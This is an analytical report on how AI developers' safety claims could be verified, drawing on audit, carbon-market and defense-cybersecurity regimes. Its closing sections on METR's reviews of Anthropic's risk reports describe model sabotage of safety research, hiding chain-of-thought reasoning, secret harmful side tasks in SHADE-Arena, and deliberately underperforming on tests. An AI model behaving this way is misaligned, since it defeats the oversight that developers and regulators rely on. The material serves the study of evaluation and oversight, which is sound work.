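OpenAI's *Trust Portal* announces a Type 2 report for July 2025 through June 2026 that covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity. The previous report's period ended on June 30, 2025, so there is no gap between the two. Customers can read the full report after logging in. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products each of its outside audits covers, among them ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex and the interface through which other companies use its models. It describes these audits as covering security and privacy controls.

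Anthropic lists Type 1 and Type 2 reports among the credentials for its commercial products. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, states in *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026) that customers' requests to Claude are processed within the environment the Type 2 report covers.

None of this is an opinion on dangerous-capability tests. A SOC 2 examination assesses whether the company's controls gave reasonable assurance that it would keep its commitments to customers, such as encrypting their data. A finding that a model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks is not such a commitment. Adding the processing integrity category wouldn't change this, because it would cover how the product handles customers' requests, not whether a research team scored a hacking test correctly. Developers also run many of these tests before a model is part of any product, probably on systems the report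 doesn't cover.

METR's report comes closer, because it covers the platform METR uses to run its AI evaluations. The description includes isolated environments for running models, limits on which staff can use which models, and a full audit log. But the auditor concluded only that METR's security controls were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025. Because this was a Type 1 report, the auditor did not test whether the controls worked. The auditor also did not assess whether METR's tasks measure dangerous abilities or whether its scores are right. By the time the auditor signed the report in December, METR had changed the main software it used for evaluations.

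The report may still help METR get the access it needs. METR treats the performance, and even the existence, of unreleased models as sensitive information from its partners. A developer deciding whether to share this information with an outside evaluator might reasonably want another firm to have examined the evaluator's security first.

### Certification of AI management

Some developers have also obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to handle the risks of its AI. The standard requires the organization to assess risks and impacts, check its own performance and keep improving. An annex adds controls on subjects such as transparency and data governance, according to NSF, a certification body.

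The certification audit has two main stages. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* describes the first, in which the certifier examines the design of the management system, including the organization's inventory of AI systems and its assessment of their impacts. In the second, the certifier looks for evidence that staff follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Unlike a Type 2 report, it does not give outsiders a list of tests and exceptions.

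Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, issued by Schellman, in January 2025 and described it as "independent validation" that the company had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for certifiers of AI management systems, came out only later that year, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026).

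CEPA, a Washington think tank, names OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google among the other holders. It calls the certificate AI's "first global trust mark" but notes that the certificate does not guarantee that Claude cannot be misused or that ChatGPT will always be accurate. A developer could hold a valid certificate and still release a dangerous model if it had followed an acceptable process for deciding on the release.

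### Testing controls instead of outcomes

A control is a means to an outcome, but following it doesn't guarantee the outcome and isn't always necessary for it. QuesTek's rule on departing staff is meant to stop former employees from reading customers' data. The company broke the rule at least twice, though perhaps no former employee read any of the data. Another company could remove every departing employee's account on time and still lose its data to a hacker.

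An accounting firm could assess an AI developer's testing department using the methods of a Type 2 report and criteria written for the purpose. The table lists some controls the firm might examine.

| Control | How a verifier could test it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system logs every test run automatically | Start several runs and look for them in the log | Staff run other tests on a different system |
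| Two people approve each change to the scoring script | Inspect approvals for a sample of changes | Both people accept a poor scoring rule |
| Managers set the danger threshold before testing starts | Compare the dates of the decision and the first run | The threshold is too high |
| Testers use the best available tools | Compare the tools in a sample of runs with an approved list | The list is out of date |

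A developer may test several models in a year, and a verifier who confirms each score has to start again with every model. A Type 2 report on the developer's controls could cover the testing process for the whole year, including tests of models that did not exist when the engagement began. It would also give the developer a reason to keep good records between the verifier's visits, since the verifier might sample any run in the period. But if the tasks are a poor measure of real hacking, even a developer with good controls will repeat the same mistake with every model.

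## Checking self-reported emissions in carbon markets

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, a carbon market, power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They measure their own emissions, and every tonne they leave out saves them the price of an allowance. A regulator approves each company's measurement method before the company uses it, and outside verifiers check the figures so that, in the words of a European Commission guide (2022), "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported".

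### From monitoring plan to penalty

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) requires plant operators and airlines to monitor emissions according to a plan that the national regulator has approved. For a gas-fired power station, the plan identifies the gas meters and sets out the calculation. Burning one terajoule of natural gas releases about 56 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a station that burned 7,000 terajoules in a year would report about 392,000 tonnes. The operator must tell the regulator if it changes the method, and must get approval for significant changes.

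After the year ends, the operator writes an emissions report and hires an accredited verifier. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) requires the verifier to aim for reasonable assurance. The verifier traces the figures from the meters to the final report, recalculates them and compares them with outside records. For airlines, it must look for missing flights in air traffic data, such as data from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. On a site visit, it inspects the meters and looks for sources of emissions that the plan doesn't list. It may skip the visit at some simple plants, including smaller ones that burn only metered natural gas, but not in its first year there or for more than two years in a row.

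The verifier must report any breach of the monitoring rules that it finds in a plan, even if the regulator has approved the plan. It can also withhold a satisfactory opinion because data are missing. If an operator can't get approval in time for its method of filling a data gap, the verifier checks that the resulting estimate isn't too low, so the operator shouldn't be able to save money by losing its records.

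The operator must submit the verified report by 31 March and hand over its allowances by 30 September, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. If it hands over too few, it pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne not covered, and still owes the missing allowances. The authorities also publish its name. Ireland's environmental regulator, the EPA, requires an improvement report by 30 June from any operator whose verifier reported outstanding errors or recommendations. The next year's verifier checks what the operator did about them.

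### How large an error can pass

The EU verification regulation sets fixed materiality limits, whereas a financial auditor sets materiality separately for each client. The limit is 5% of reported emissions for plants that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2% for larger ones. A plant that reports 400,000 tonnes has a limit of 20,000 tonnes, while one that reports 600,000 has a limit of 12,000. If each plant left out 15,000 tonnes, the error would exceed the limit only at the larger plant. At an assumed allowance price of €70, the omission would be worth €1.05 million to either operator.

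Operators must correct every error the verifier brings to them, whatever its size, and the verifier may treat an error below the limit as material because of its nature or circumstances. Operators are therefore not free to under-report up to the limit. The limit matters more for errors that nobody finds, because it influences how much data the verifier samples. If every plant under-reported by 1%, all of them could receive satisfactory opinions even though the market's true emissions were about 1% above the reported total.

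Measuring equipment such as gas meters is never perfectly accurate, so the regulation does not count a reading as a misstatement if its error is within the permitted uncertainty.

### Who checks the verifiers

Each country's national accreditation body assesses verifiers, and these bodies evaluate one another. Accreditation covers particular industries, so a firm accredited only for cement works cannot sign an airline's report. Before a verifier issues any report, a qualified reviewer who took no part in the work examines the file. The regulator can demand the verifier's working papers and exchanges information about verifiers with the accreditation body every year.

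Companies still choose and pay their verifiers, but with some restrictions. A verifier cannot check a monitoring system that it helped to design. A lead auditor who has worked at the same plant for five consecutive years must take a three-year break from it. The contract must also let the verifier charge for extra time if it finds errors. This reduces the verifier's incentive to stop early under a fixed fee.

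It is hard to tell how well these checks work. More than 11% of ship operators failed to comply for 2024, their first year in the system, more than triple the rate for other companies, according to Carbon Pulse's *Lost at sea* (2025). But an operator that under-reported its emissions and handed over enough allowances to cover the reported amount would count as compliant. The market's best-known fraud involved trading rather than measurement. In 2008 and 2009, criminals bought allowances free of value-added tax, charged their own buyers the tax and disappeared with the money. Europol put the loss to governments at about €5 billion. To estimate how many emissions reports are false, someone would have to measure a random sample of plants a second time.

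### Random auditors in Gujarat

Researchers took such second measurements in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who visit three times a year and, unlike EU verifiers, measure air and water pollution themselves. The Gujarat evidence is therefore more relevant to choosing, paying and supervising outsiders than to checking a company's own data.

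Under the rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges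 then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check their readings. For airborne particles, these auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

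The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms signing up. Some misreporting continued, because auditors in the reformed system still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

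Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity for pollution slightly above the limit, but it did so more than 70% of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

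The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. The changes probably also depended on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still filed a false report, and auditors known for leniency would still have attracted clients if they had not been randomly assigned.

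The reform did not solve missing reports. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of plants in the reformed system filed no audit, a rate similar to that of the year before the experiment. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were less likely to file. Repeat readings, which can expose a false report, are less helpful when a plant files nothing.

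### Continuous monitors in Surat

Gujarat's regulator later made missing data expensive for plants. In 2019 it opened a market in particulate pollution around Surat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the market with another randomized experiment. All 318 plants in the study had to install devices that monitored emissions continuously. The experiment placed 162 plants in the market and left 156 under the ordinary limits. Plants in the market had to hold a permit for every kilogram they emitted during each period of four to six weeks. They also paid a deposit, from which the regulator deducted any fines.

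Plants in the market held enough permits in 99% of cases. Before the market opened, only 66% of plants had met the ordinary limits, though the two rates measure different things. Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants outside it, partly because the regulator cut the total allowed from 280 to 170 tonnes a month after data from the monitors showed that the original total was too high.

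An earlier randomized trial found that installing the monitors alone had no effect on emissions. Under the ordinary rules, the regulator could not legally use their readings to penalize a plant, but in the market, plants needed a permit for every recorded kilogram. When a monitor stopped sending data, the regulator charged the plant for estimated emissions, and the estimate rose with the share of missing data. Throughout the experiment, plants in the market sent more complete data than plants outside it.

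Greenstone and colleagues helped design the market they evaluated and sat on its oversight committee, so a similar result from researchers with no part in the design would be reassuring. According to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, Gujarat has begun setting up a second market in Ahmedabad.

### An approved test plan for AI

An AI developer could submit a test plan, just as a power station submits a monitoring plan. For the hacking test in which a model solved 12 of 100 tasks, the plan would list the tasks, the scoring rule, the threshold of 20, the tools available to the model and the number of runs. If the plan specified three runs and the run log showed ten, the verifier could report a breach without deciding which of the ten scores was right. The developer would also find it harder to loosen the scoring rule after seeing a bad result.

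Advance approval would make selective reporting a violation but would not necessarily reveal it. A developer could try out the tasks privately before submitting the plan, or run extra tests on a system that the verifier never sees. Surat's rule for missing data suggests a partial remedy. Any planned run without a usable log would be treated as if the model had crossed the threshold, which would give the developer a strong reason to keep its records. However, the regulator in Surat knew which chimneys had monitors, so it could see when one stopped reporting. An AI test that nobody planned or logged would leave no missing record for the verifier to notice.

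AI verifiers could be accredited by type of test, with separate approval for hacking and biology tests, much as the EU accredits emissions verifiers by industry. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could oversee accreditation. If developers paid into a common fund, the accrediting body could also assign verifiers at random, as in Gujarat. Random assignment would require a good supply of interchangeable verifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and their work was standardized and took about a day per visit. AI verifiers are scarcer and need time to learn a developer's systems. For settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year.

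A second verifier could also re-run a random 20% of the tests. In one respect this would be easier than repeating a pollution reading, because a saved model does not change in the ten days between visits. But re-runs would do little to change a developer's behaviour if crossing the threshold had no consequences. Surat's monitors likewise did little until the regulator could charge for the emissions they recorded.

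The EU's fixed tolerance for error would be harder to copy. Five percent of 12 solved tasks is 0.6 of a task, but if a model has a 12% chance of solving each task, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of about 3.2 tasks. The developer would need about 113 runs to estimate the average score to within 0.6 of a task with 95% confidence. A more practical rule might set the number of runs in advance and require stronger safeguards if the uncertainty around the average reached the threshold. This would resemble how the EU separates meter uncertainty from misstatement.

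### Why a capability is harder to certify than a tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same quantity whether it comes from a cement kiln or a jet engine, and two competent verifiers with good meters should arrive at nearly the same figure. A score on a hacking test, however, depends on which tasks are chosen and how well the testers draw out the model's abilities. A regulator that approved the test plan would have to judge the tasks, the testers' methods and the threshold, and experts may disagree about all three.

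An earlier pollution market in Chile had trouble because it regulated the capacity of plants' boilers instead of their emissions, which Greenstone and colleagues say the authorities had limited means of measuring. Most ways to reduce particulate pollution work after the fuel has burned, so a plant got no credit for running its filters more. The market eventually disbanded after many plants switched to natural gas, which made boiler capacity an even poorer guide to pollution. An AI model's test score is also an indirect measure of its abilities. A developer could train a model to do badly on the approved kind of task while leaving most of its ability to attack real networks intact, and a verifier who confirmed the score would have no reason to object.

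If many developers tested their models under similar plans, a regulator could look for a cluster of results just below the limit, the pattern that exposed the auditors in Gujarat. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so it could take years to collect enough results to detect a cluster.

Test plans would also go out of date faster than monitoring plans. A power station can use the same meters for years, while testers may find a better way to bring out a model's abilities within months. If every improvement needed approval, developers might test new models with old methods. A regulator could avoid this by treating the approved plan as a minimum and letting developers use stronger methods, as long as they report what they find.

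## Self-assessment and certification in US defense cybersecurity

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. With that many suppliers, it would be hard for the department to require an outside verifier for each one, as the EU's carbon market does for every power station. The department designed its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to send outside assessors only to contractors with the more sensitive information. The rest assess their own security, and a company that lies about the result may have to pay millions of dollars. In July 2026 the department suspended the outside assessments before most of them became compulsory, so the program now depends mainly on self-assessment.

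### Why the Pentagon wanted outside checks

Defense contractors hold a lot of unclassified information that could help a foreign government, such as technical drawings of a weapon part. The government calls this controlled unclassified information. Since 2017, contractors that handle it have had to follow 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, on matters such as staff training and two-factor login. But for eight years the government largely took contractors' word that they complied, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

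In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements, and the department began developing CMMC in response. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found violations at all ten. This suggests that the problem was widespread, but it doesn't show how insecure the contractors were, since a single lapse among 110 requirements counts as a violation.

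The first version of CMMC drew complaints about its cost and complexity, especially from small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of defense contractors. The Pentagon simplified the program and completed the new version in 2024. For most contractors, CMMC added ways of checking existing security requirements but no new requirements.

### What triggers each level

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses | How often | Status in late 2026 |
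|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The contractor | Every year | In force |
| 2, self-assessment | Controlled unclassified information unrelated to defense | 110 | The contractor | Every three years | In force, for all Level 2 contractors |
| 2, certification | Controlled unclassified information related to defense | 110 | An accredited private firm | Every three years | Suspended |
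| 3 | Critical information that needs more protection than Level 2 gives | 134 | A Pentagon assessment center | Every three years | Suspended |

The office buying the goods or services chooses the level, based on how sensitive the necessary data are, and states it in the call for bids. A contractor therefore can't move itself to an easier level by reporting good security.

At every CMMC level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company meets the requirements and will continue to meet them. A Level 2 self-assessment lapses without this affirmation, according to the Pentagon. Without the annual affirmations, a CMMC assessment would resemble a Type 1 SOC 2 report, which covers a single date.

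### How the scoring works

A contractor that meets all 110 requirements at Level 2 scores 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, depending on how serious the gap is, and the lowest possible score is −203. Under the program's regulation, a contractor needs at least 88 points for conditional status, which lets it win contracts but gives it 180 days to fix the remaining gaps and have them reassessed. At Level 1, a contractor must meet all 15 requirements from the start.

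A contractor also cannot postpone any requirement worth more than one point, with a narrow exception for encryption, and it cannot postpone some one-point requirements either. A contractor with 22 one-point gaps scores exactly 88 and may qualify, while one with a single five-point gap scores 105 and does not. This stops a contractor from making up for a serious weakness with many small precautions.

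A count such as 12 solved hacking tasks out of 100 has no such protection. If one of the 12 was a complete attack on a well-defended network, the total would hide the most important result. A developer could instead name certain tasks in advance and treat success at any of them as crossing the threshold.

### MORSECORP's 104 and −142

In January 2021, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts software company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022, a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, which meant it had lost 252 points instead of six. No requirement is worth more than five points, so the company must have failed at least 51 of the 110 requirements. It did not correct the score in the government's database until June 2023, three months after a government subpoena. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees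 to Pay $4.6 Million* describes the settlement in which the company admitted these facts.

The case began when MORSECORP's head of security sued the company in January 2023, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025). The lawsuit relied on the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the government recovers. In March 2025, MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the head of security received $851,000.

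*For Better or MORSE* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) describes the settlement as the first to rest on a contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one. After July 2022, MORSECORP would have had difficulty claiming that the 104 was an honest mistake. Other companies might conclude that not asking a consultant is safer. A company that deliberately avoids learning its score can still be liable, but the government may have more trouble proving what the company knew.

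Liability also deters false scores only if companies expect to be caught. The Small Business Administration estimates that CMMC can cost a small company about $594,000 in total. If a company had to spend that much to comply, and an exposed false score would cost it the $4.6 million that MORSECORP paid, lying would be cheaper on average when the chance of exposure was below about 13%. Legal fees, lost contracts and reputational damage would make lying less attractive, but MORSECORP's false score stood for two years before an insider sued.

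### The suspended rollout

The Pentagon began putting CMMC requirements into contracts on November 10, 2025, at first requiring only self-assessment. From November 10, 2026, many Level 2 contractors would have needed a certificate from an accredited firm to compete for contracts. Level 3 assessments were to follow in 2027, and the program was to reach all covered contracts in 2028.

The November 2026 step did not take place. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), issued on July 13, suspended everything after the first phase and began a 60-day review. The Pentagon told contracting officers to remove requirements for private or government assessments from existing calls for bids and contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves, and the government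 plans to assess some of them directly.

The Pentagon's main reason for the pause was the cost to small businesses. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more suppliers quickly, in a memo quoted in Ramish and Prince's *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (2026). The Pentagon had estimated that a first Level 2 certification would cost a small company about $102,000. Of that, $31,000 was for the assessment firm, and most of the rest was for the company's own preparation and staff time. CSIS points out that some critics confuse the cost of an outside assessment with the larger cost of meeting the security requirements. If the $102,000 and $594,000 estimates are comparable, the assessment firm's fee is about 5% of the total. Much of the rest pays for security that contractors should have had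 since 2017.

There were also too few assessors. In December 2025 the program had 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. To assess them all every three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 assessments a year, more than one every working day. Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* reports that contractors were already booking assessments months in advance. By May 2026 there were only around 100 firms, and *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said the program needed thousands.

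Pentagon officials had told GAO that they could handle such problems by waiving assessments. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose.

Expanding quickly would also have made it harder to keep up standards among assessors. The Pentagon assesses the security of each private assessment firm before an outside accreditation body authorizes it. The Pentagon's inspector general audited this process and recommended a quality check to ensure that each firm had met every requirement before it began work. Eight of the audit's nine recommendations remain open.

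The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked industry about reform, and more than half supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Davies told a conference that security needs continuous attention and that a certificate shows only how a company was doing on one date. That is a fair criticism of a three-year certificate, but it applies equally to the three-yearly self-assessments that remain in force. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed any loosening of the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026).

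In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, these include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards and possibly a narrower restart of certification. The Pentagon had not approved any of them by the end of the month.

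MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by the security company Redspin were still working toward Level 2 certification or already had it. Certification may still help contractors win work from larger ones. It could also offer some legal protection, since Ramish and Prince expect contractors' own statements to face closer scrutiny now that outsiders aren't checking them.

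### What could sort AI models into tiers

A similar system for AI would let developers assess their least dangerous models themselves, with a senior executive signing the result. More dangerous models would need an accredited verifier, and the most dangerous would go to government testers. Brundage and colleagues also propose several levels of audit for AI companies. Any such system needs a rule for deciding which level of scrutiny applies.

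One possibility is the computing power used to train the model. A developer knows roughly how much this will be before training begins, and a cloud provider can confirm some of it. But it is a crude guide to danger, because better training methods allow newer models to match older ones with less computing power, and a small model trained on biology data could be more dangerous in that field than a much larger general one.

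A regulator could also look at how people will use the model. A model that anyone can download, or that can operate laboratory equipment, could do more harm than the same model behind a closely monitored interface. Outsiders can observe some of this use after release, but they know much less about models that a developer uses only internally.

A model's dangerous abilities are closest to what a regulator cares about, but someone has to test the model to measure them. The test results that decide how much checking a model needs may therefore be the same results that need checking. CMMC avoids this problem because the Pentagon can tell that a drawing is sensitive without knowing anything about the contractor's security.

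### When the developer's own test decides the tier

Suppose a developer can assess its own model if the model solves fewer than 20 of 100 hacking tasks, but must hire a verifier if it solves 20 or more. The developer reports a score of 12, so it doesn't have to hire one. If better tools would have raised the score to 25, the developer has underestimated its model and, as a result, avoided the check most likely to catch the error. Verifiers would spend their time checking high scores, which developers have little reason to exaggerate.

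A developer could get into the lower tier without falsifying anything by reporting only the lowest of several scores. Even if its model solved 25 tasks on average, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs scored below 20.

The regulator could instead set a model's minimum tier based on computing power and its planned use, and let test results raise the tier but never lower it. This would be closer to CMMC, in which the buyer sets the level. Some harmless models would then face unnecessary checks. CMMC has a similar problem, because large contractors often demand Level 2 from subcontractors that don't currently need sensitive information, in case they have to share some with them later.

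Alternatively, for every advanced model, a verifier could check the test that decides the model's tier and leave the other tests to the developer. The Pentagon needed to ration outside assessments because it had 80,000 contractors, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. Checking one test for each model might therefore be feasible, even though each check would take more specialized work. For less advanced models, a regulator could verify a random sample of low scores.

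Legal liability could support these checks, but the False Claims Act would seldom apply, because it covers claims for government money. A false safety result might count if it helped a developer win or keep a federal contract, but probably not if the developer only published it. AI laws can set their own penalties. Either way, the developer's claim would have to be specific enough to disprove. "We tested the model thoroughly" would be hard to disprove, but an executive could sign a statement that 12 was the highest score in any run of the test on the released model, and promise to correct it within 30 days of learning of a higher one. If an outside tester later reached 25 with better tools, the developer would have to report the new score and move the model to the higher tier.

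A statement about every run would also give employees a specific claim to challenge. In the MORSECORP case, an employee exposed a score that the government had accepted for two years. People who run an AI developer's tests may know that a run is missing from the records given to a verifier. They would be more likely to report it if the law protected them from dismissal and, as the False Claims Act does, gave them a share of any penalty.

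## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

Between October 2025 and May 2026, the AI testing nonprofit METR published three reviews of risk reports by Anthropic. In a risk report, a developer argues, with evidence, that its models pose a stated level of danger. The reviews are the fullest public example so far of an outsider checking an AI developer's safety claims. Anthropic gave METR confidential material and answered its questions. METR runs on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a lot of free access to their models. METR had no legal power to demand records, so it could examine only what Anthropic agreed to show it.

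### What a sabotage risk report argues

In 2025, Anthropic's published safety policy committed it to writing a detailed case about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, once its models passed a certain level of ability. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explain that the company wrote its first such report early, as practice. Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that writes code for safety researchers could quietly spoil their experiments or slip bad data into its successor's training. The report examined nine such pathways, but not deliberate misuse by people or lesser faults such as flattery.

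The argument rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when the drafting began. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. It could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, even when told to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Some of the evidence about its ability to hide its reasoning came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must finish an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task.

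Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. That makes the claim harder to check than a score of 12 out of 100. Two readers could both accept "very low" while one takes it to mean one in a thousand and the other one in a million. Without a number, a verifier also can't work out how large an error would have to be to count as material.

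### How METR graded the claims

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full draft of its report, a copy with its planned redactions, and a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also provided sample data from earlier tests of the model's behavior and the internal evidence it had used to rule out a higher danger level. A small group at METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research, another evaluator, what it had observed when testing an early version of Opus 4.

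METR graded each major claim in three ways. For adequacy of information, it asked whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly or could easily have cleared up an ambiguity by sharing more. For analytical rigor, it asked whether the reasoning supported the claim. It then stated whether it agreed with the claim, based on evidence from Anthropic and other sources. METR called a problem "significant" if it added meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" if it made METR disagree with the report's main conclusion.

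| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| Risk | Sabotage | Sabotage | Automated research |
| Claims graded | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| METR agreed | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| METR mostly agreed | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| METR was uncertain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims with a significant problem in the reasoning | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Claims with a significant problem in the information | 3 | 0 | 0 |

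These grades are for the reports as Anthropic revised them, or was expected to revise them, in response to METR's comments. METR found no critical problems in any of the three. The share of claims with flawed reasoning rose after October 2025, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's arguments got worse, because the claims differ from one report to the next and more capable models are harder to vouch for.

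In October 2025, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about what Opus 4 could do without written reasoning. A model might have learned to act on bad goals almost by instinct, and neither its written reasoning nor Anthropic's tests would necessarily reveal those goals. METR thought this was unlikely in such a limited model, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

### Ten assumptions and one interview

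Much of METR's assessment depended on facts that only Anthropic could know, so early in the October 2025 review METR sent the company an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions. It asked Anthropic to confirm or decline to confirm each one, with a short explanation. One assumption was that no training had silently reduced the model's dangerous abilities. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test at any point in its training, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this. METR also asked whether the model had abilities that appeared only with tools or settings METR didn't know about.

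For one item, Anthropic was asked to confirm that it had not withheld any other information essential to judging how dangerous the model could be. METR had few outside records it could use to check that the disclosure was complete.

METR instead tried to use Anthropic's employees as a check on the company. It asked Anthropic to make its answers to METR available to staff. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. These two checks interfere with each other somewhat, since an employee who has read the answers can no longer take part in a blind interview.

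Anthropic used Slack to invite employees with relevant knowledge to volunteer, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. If one in five knowledgeable employees would have contradicted an answer, there would be an 80% chance that a single randomly chosen interviewee would not contradict it. With ten interviews, the chance of hearing no contradiction would fall to about 11%. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy.

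Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain confidential, so the public knows what METR asked but not which assumptions the company confirmed.

### The answer that changed

One of Anthropic's checklist answers, about the model's chain of thought (CoT), turned out to be doubtful. The CoT is the reasoning a model writes out before giving an answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to stop writing about it instead of learning not to cheat. So METR needed to know how much pressure training had put on the CoT.

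Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and acknowledged in the final version that training "did apply some optimization pressure" that probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information. According to Bowman and colleagues, the exercise also supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

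The mistake came to light because METR asked for more detail and people at Anthropic went back and looked, not because METR found it in a training log. Questioning would be much less effective against a company that knew its first answer was wrong and wanted to stand by it.

Anthropic argued, in part, that Opus 4 resembled earlier models that had caused no catastrophe. It supported this with estimates of the growth in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic explained how it had made the estimates, but METR could not directly verify them.

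METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on its own collection of examples of bad behavior. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided against this because the examples didn't closely match the behavior the monitors were built to find.

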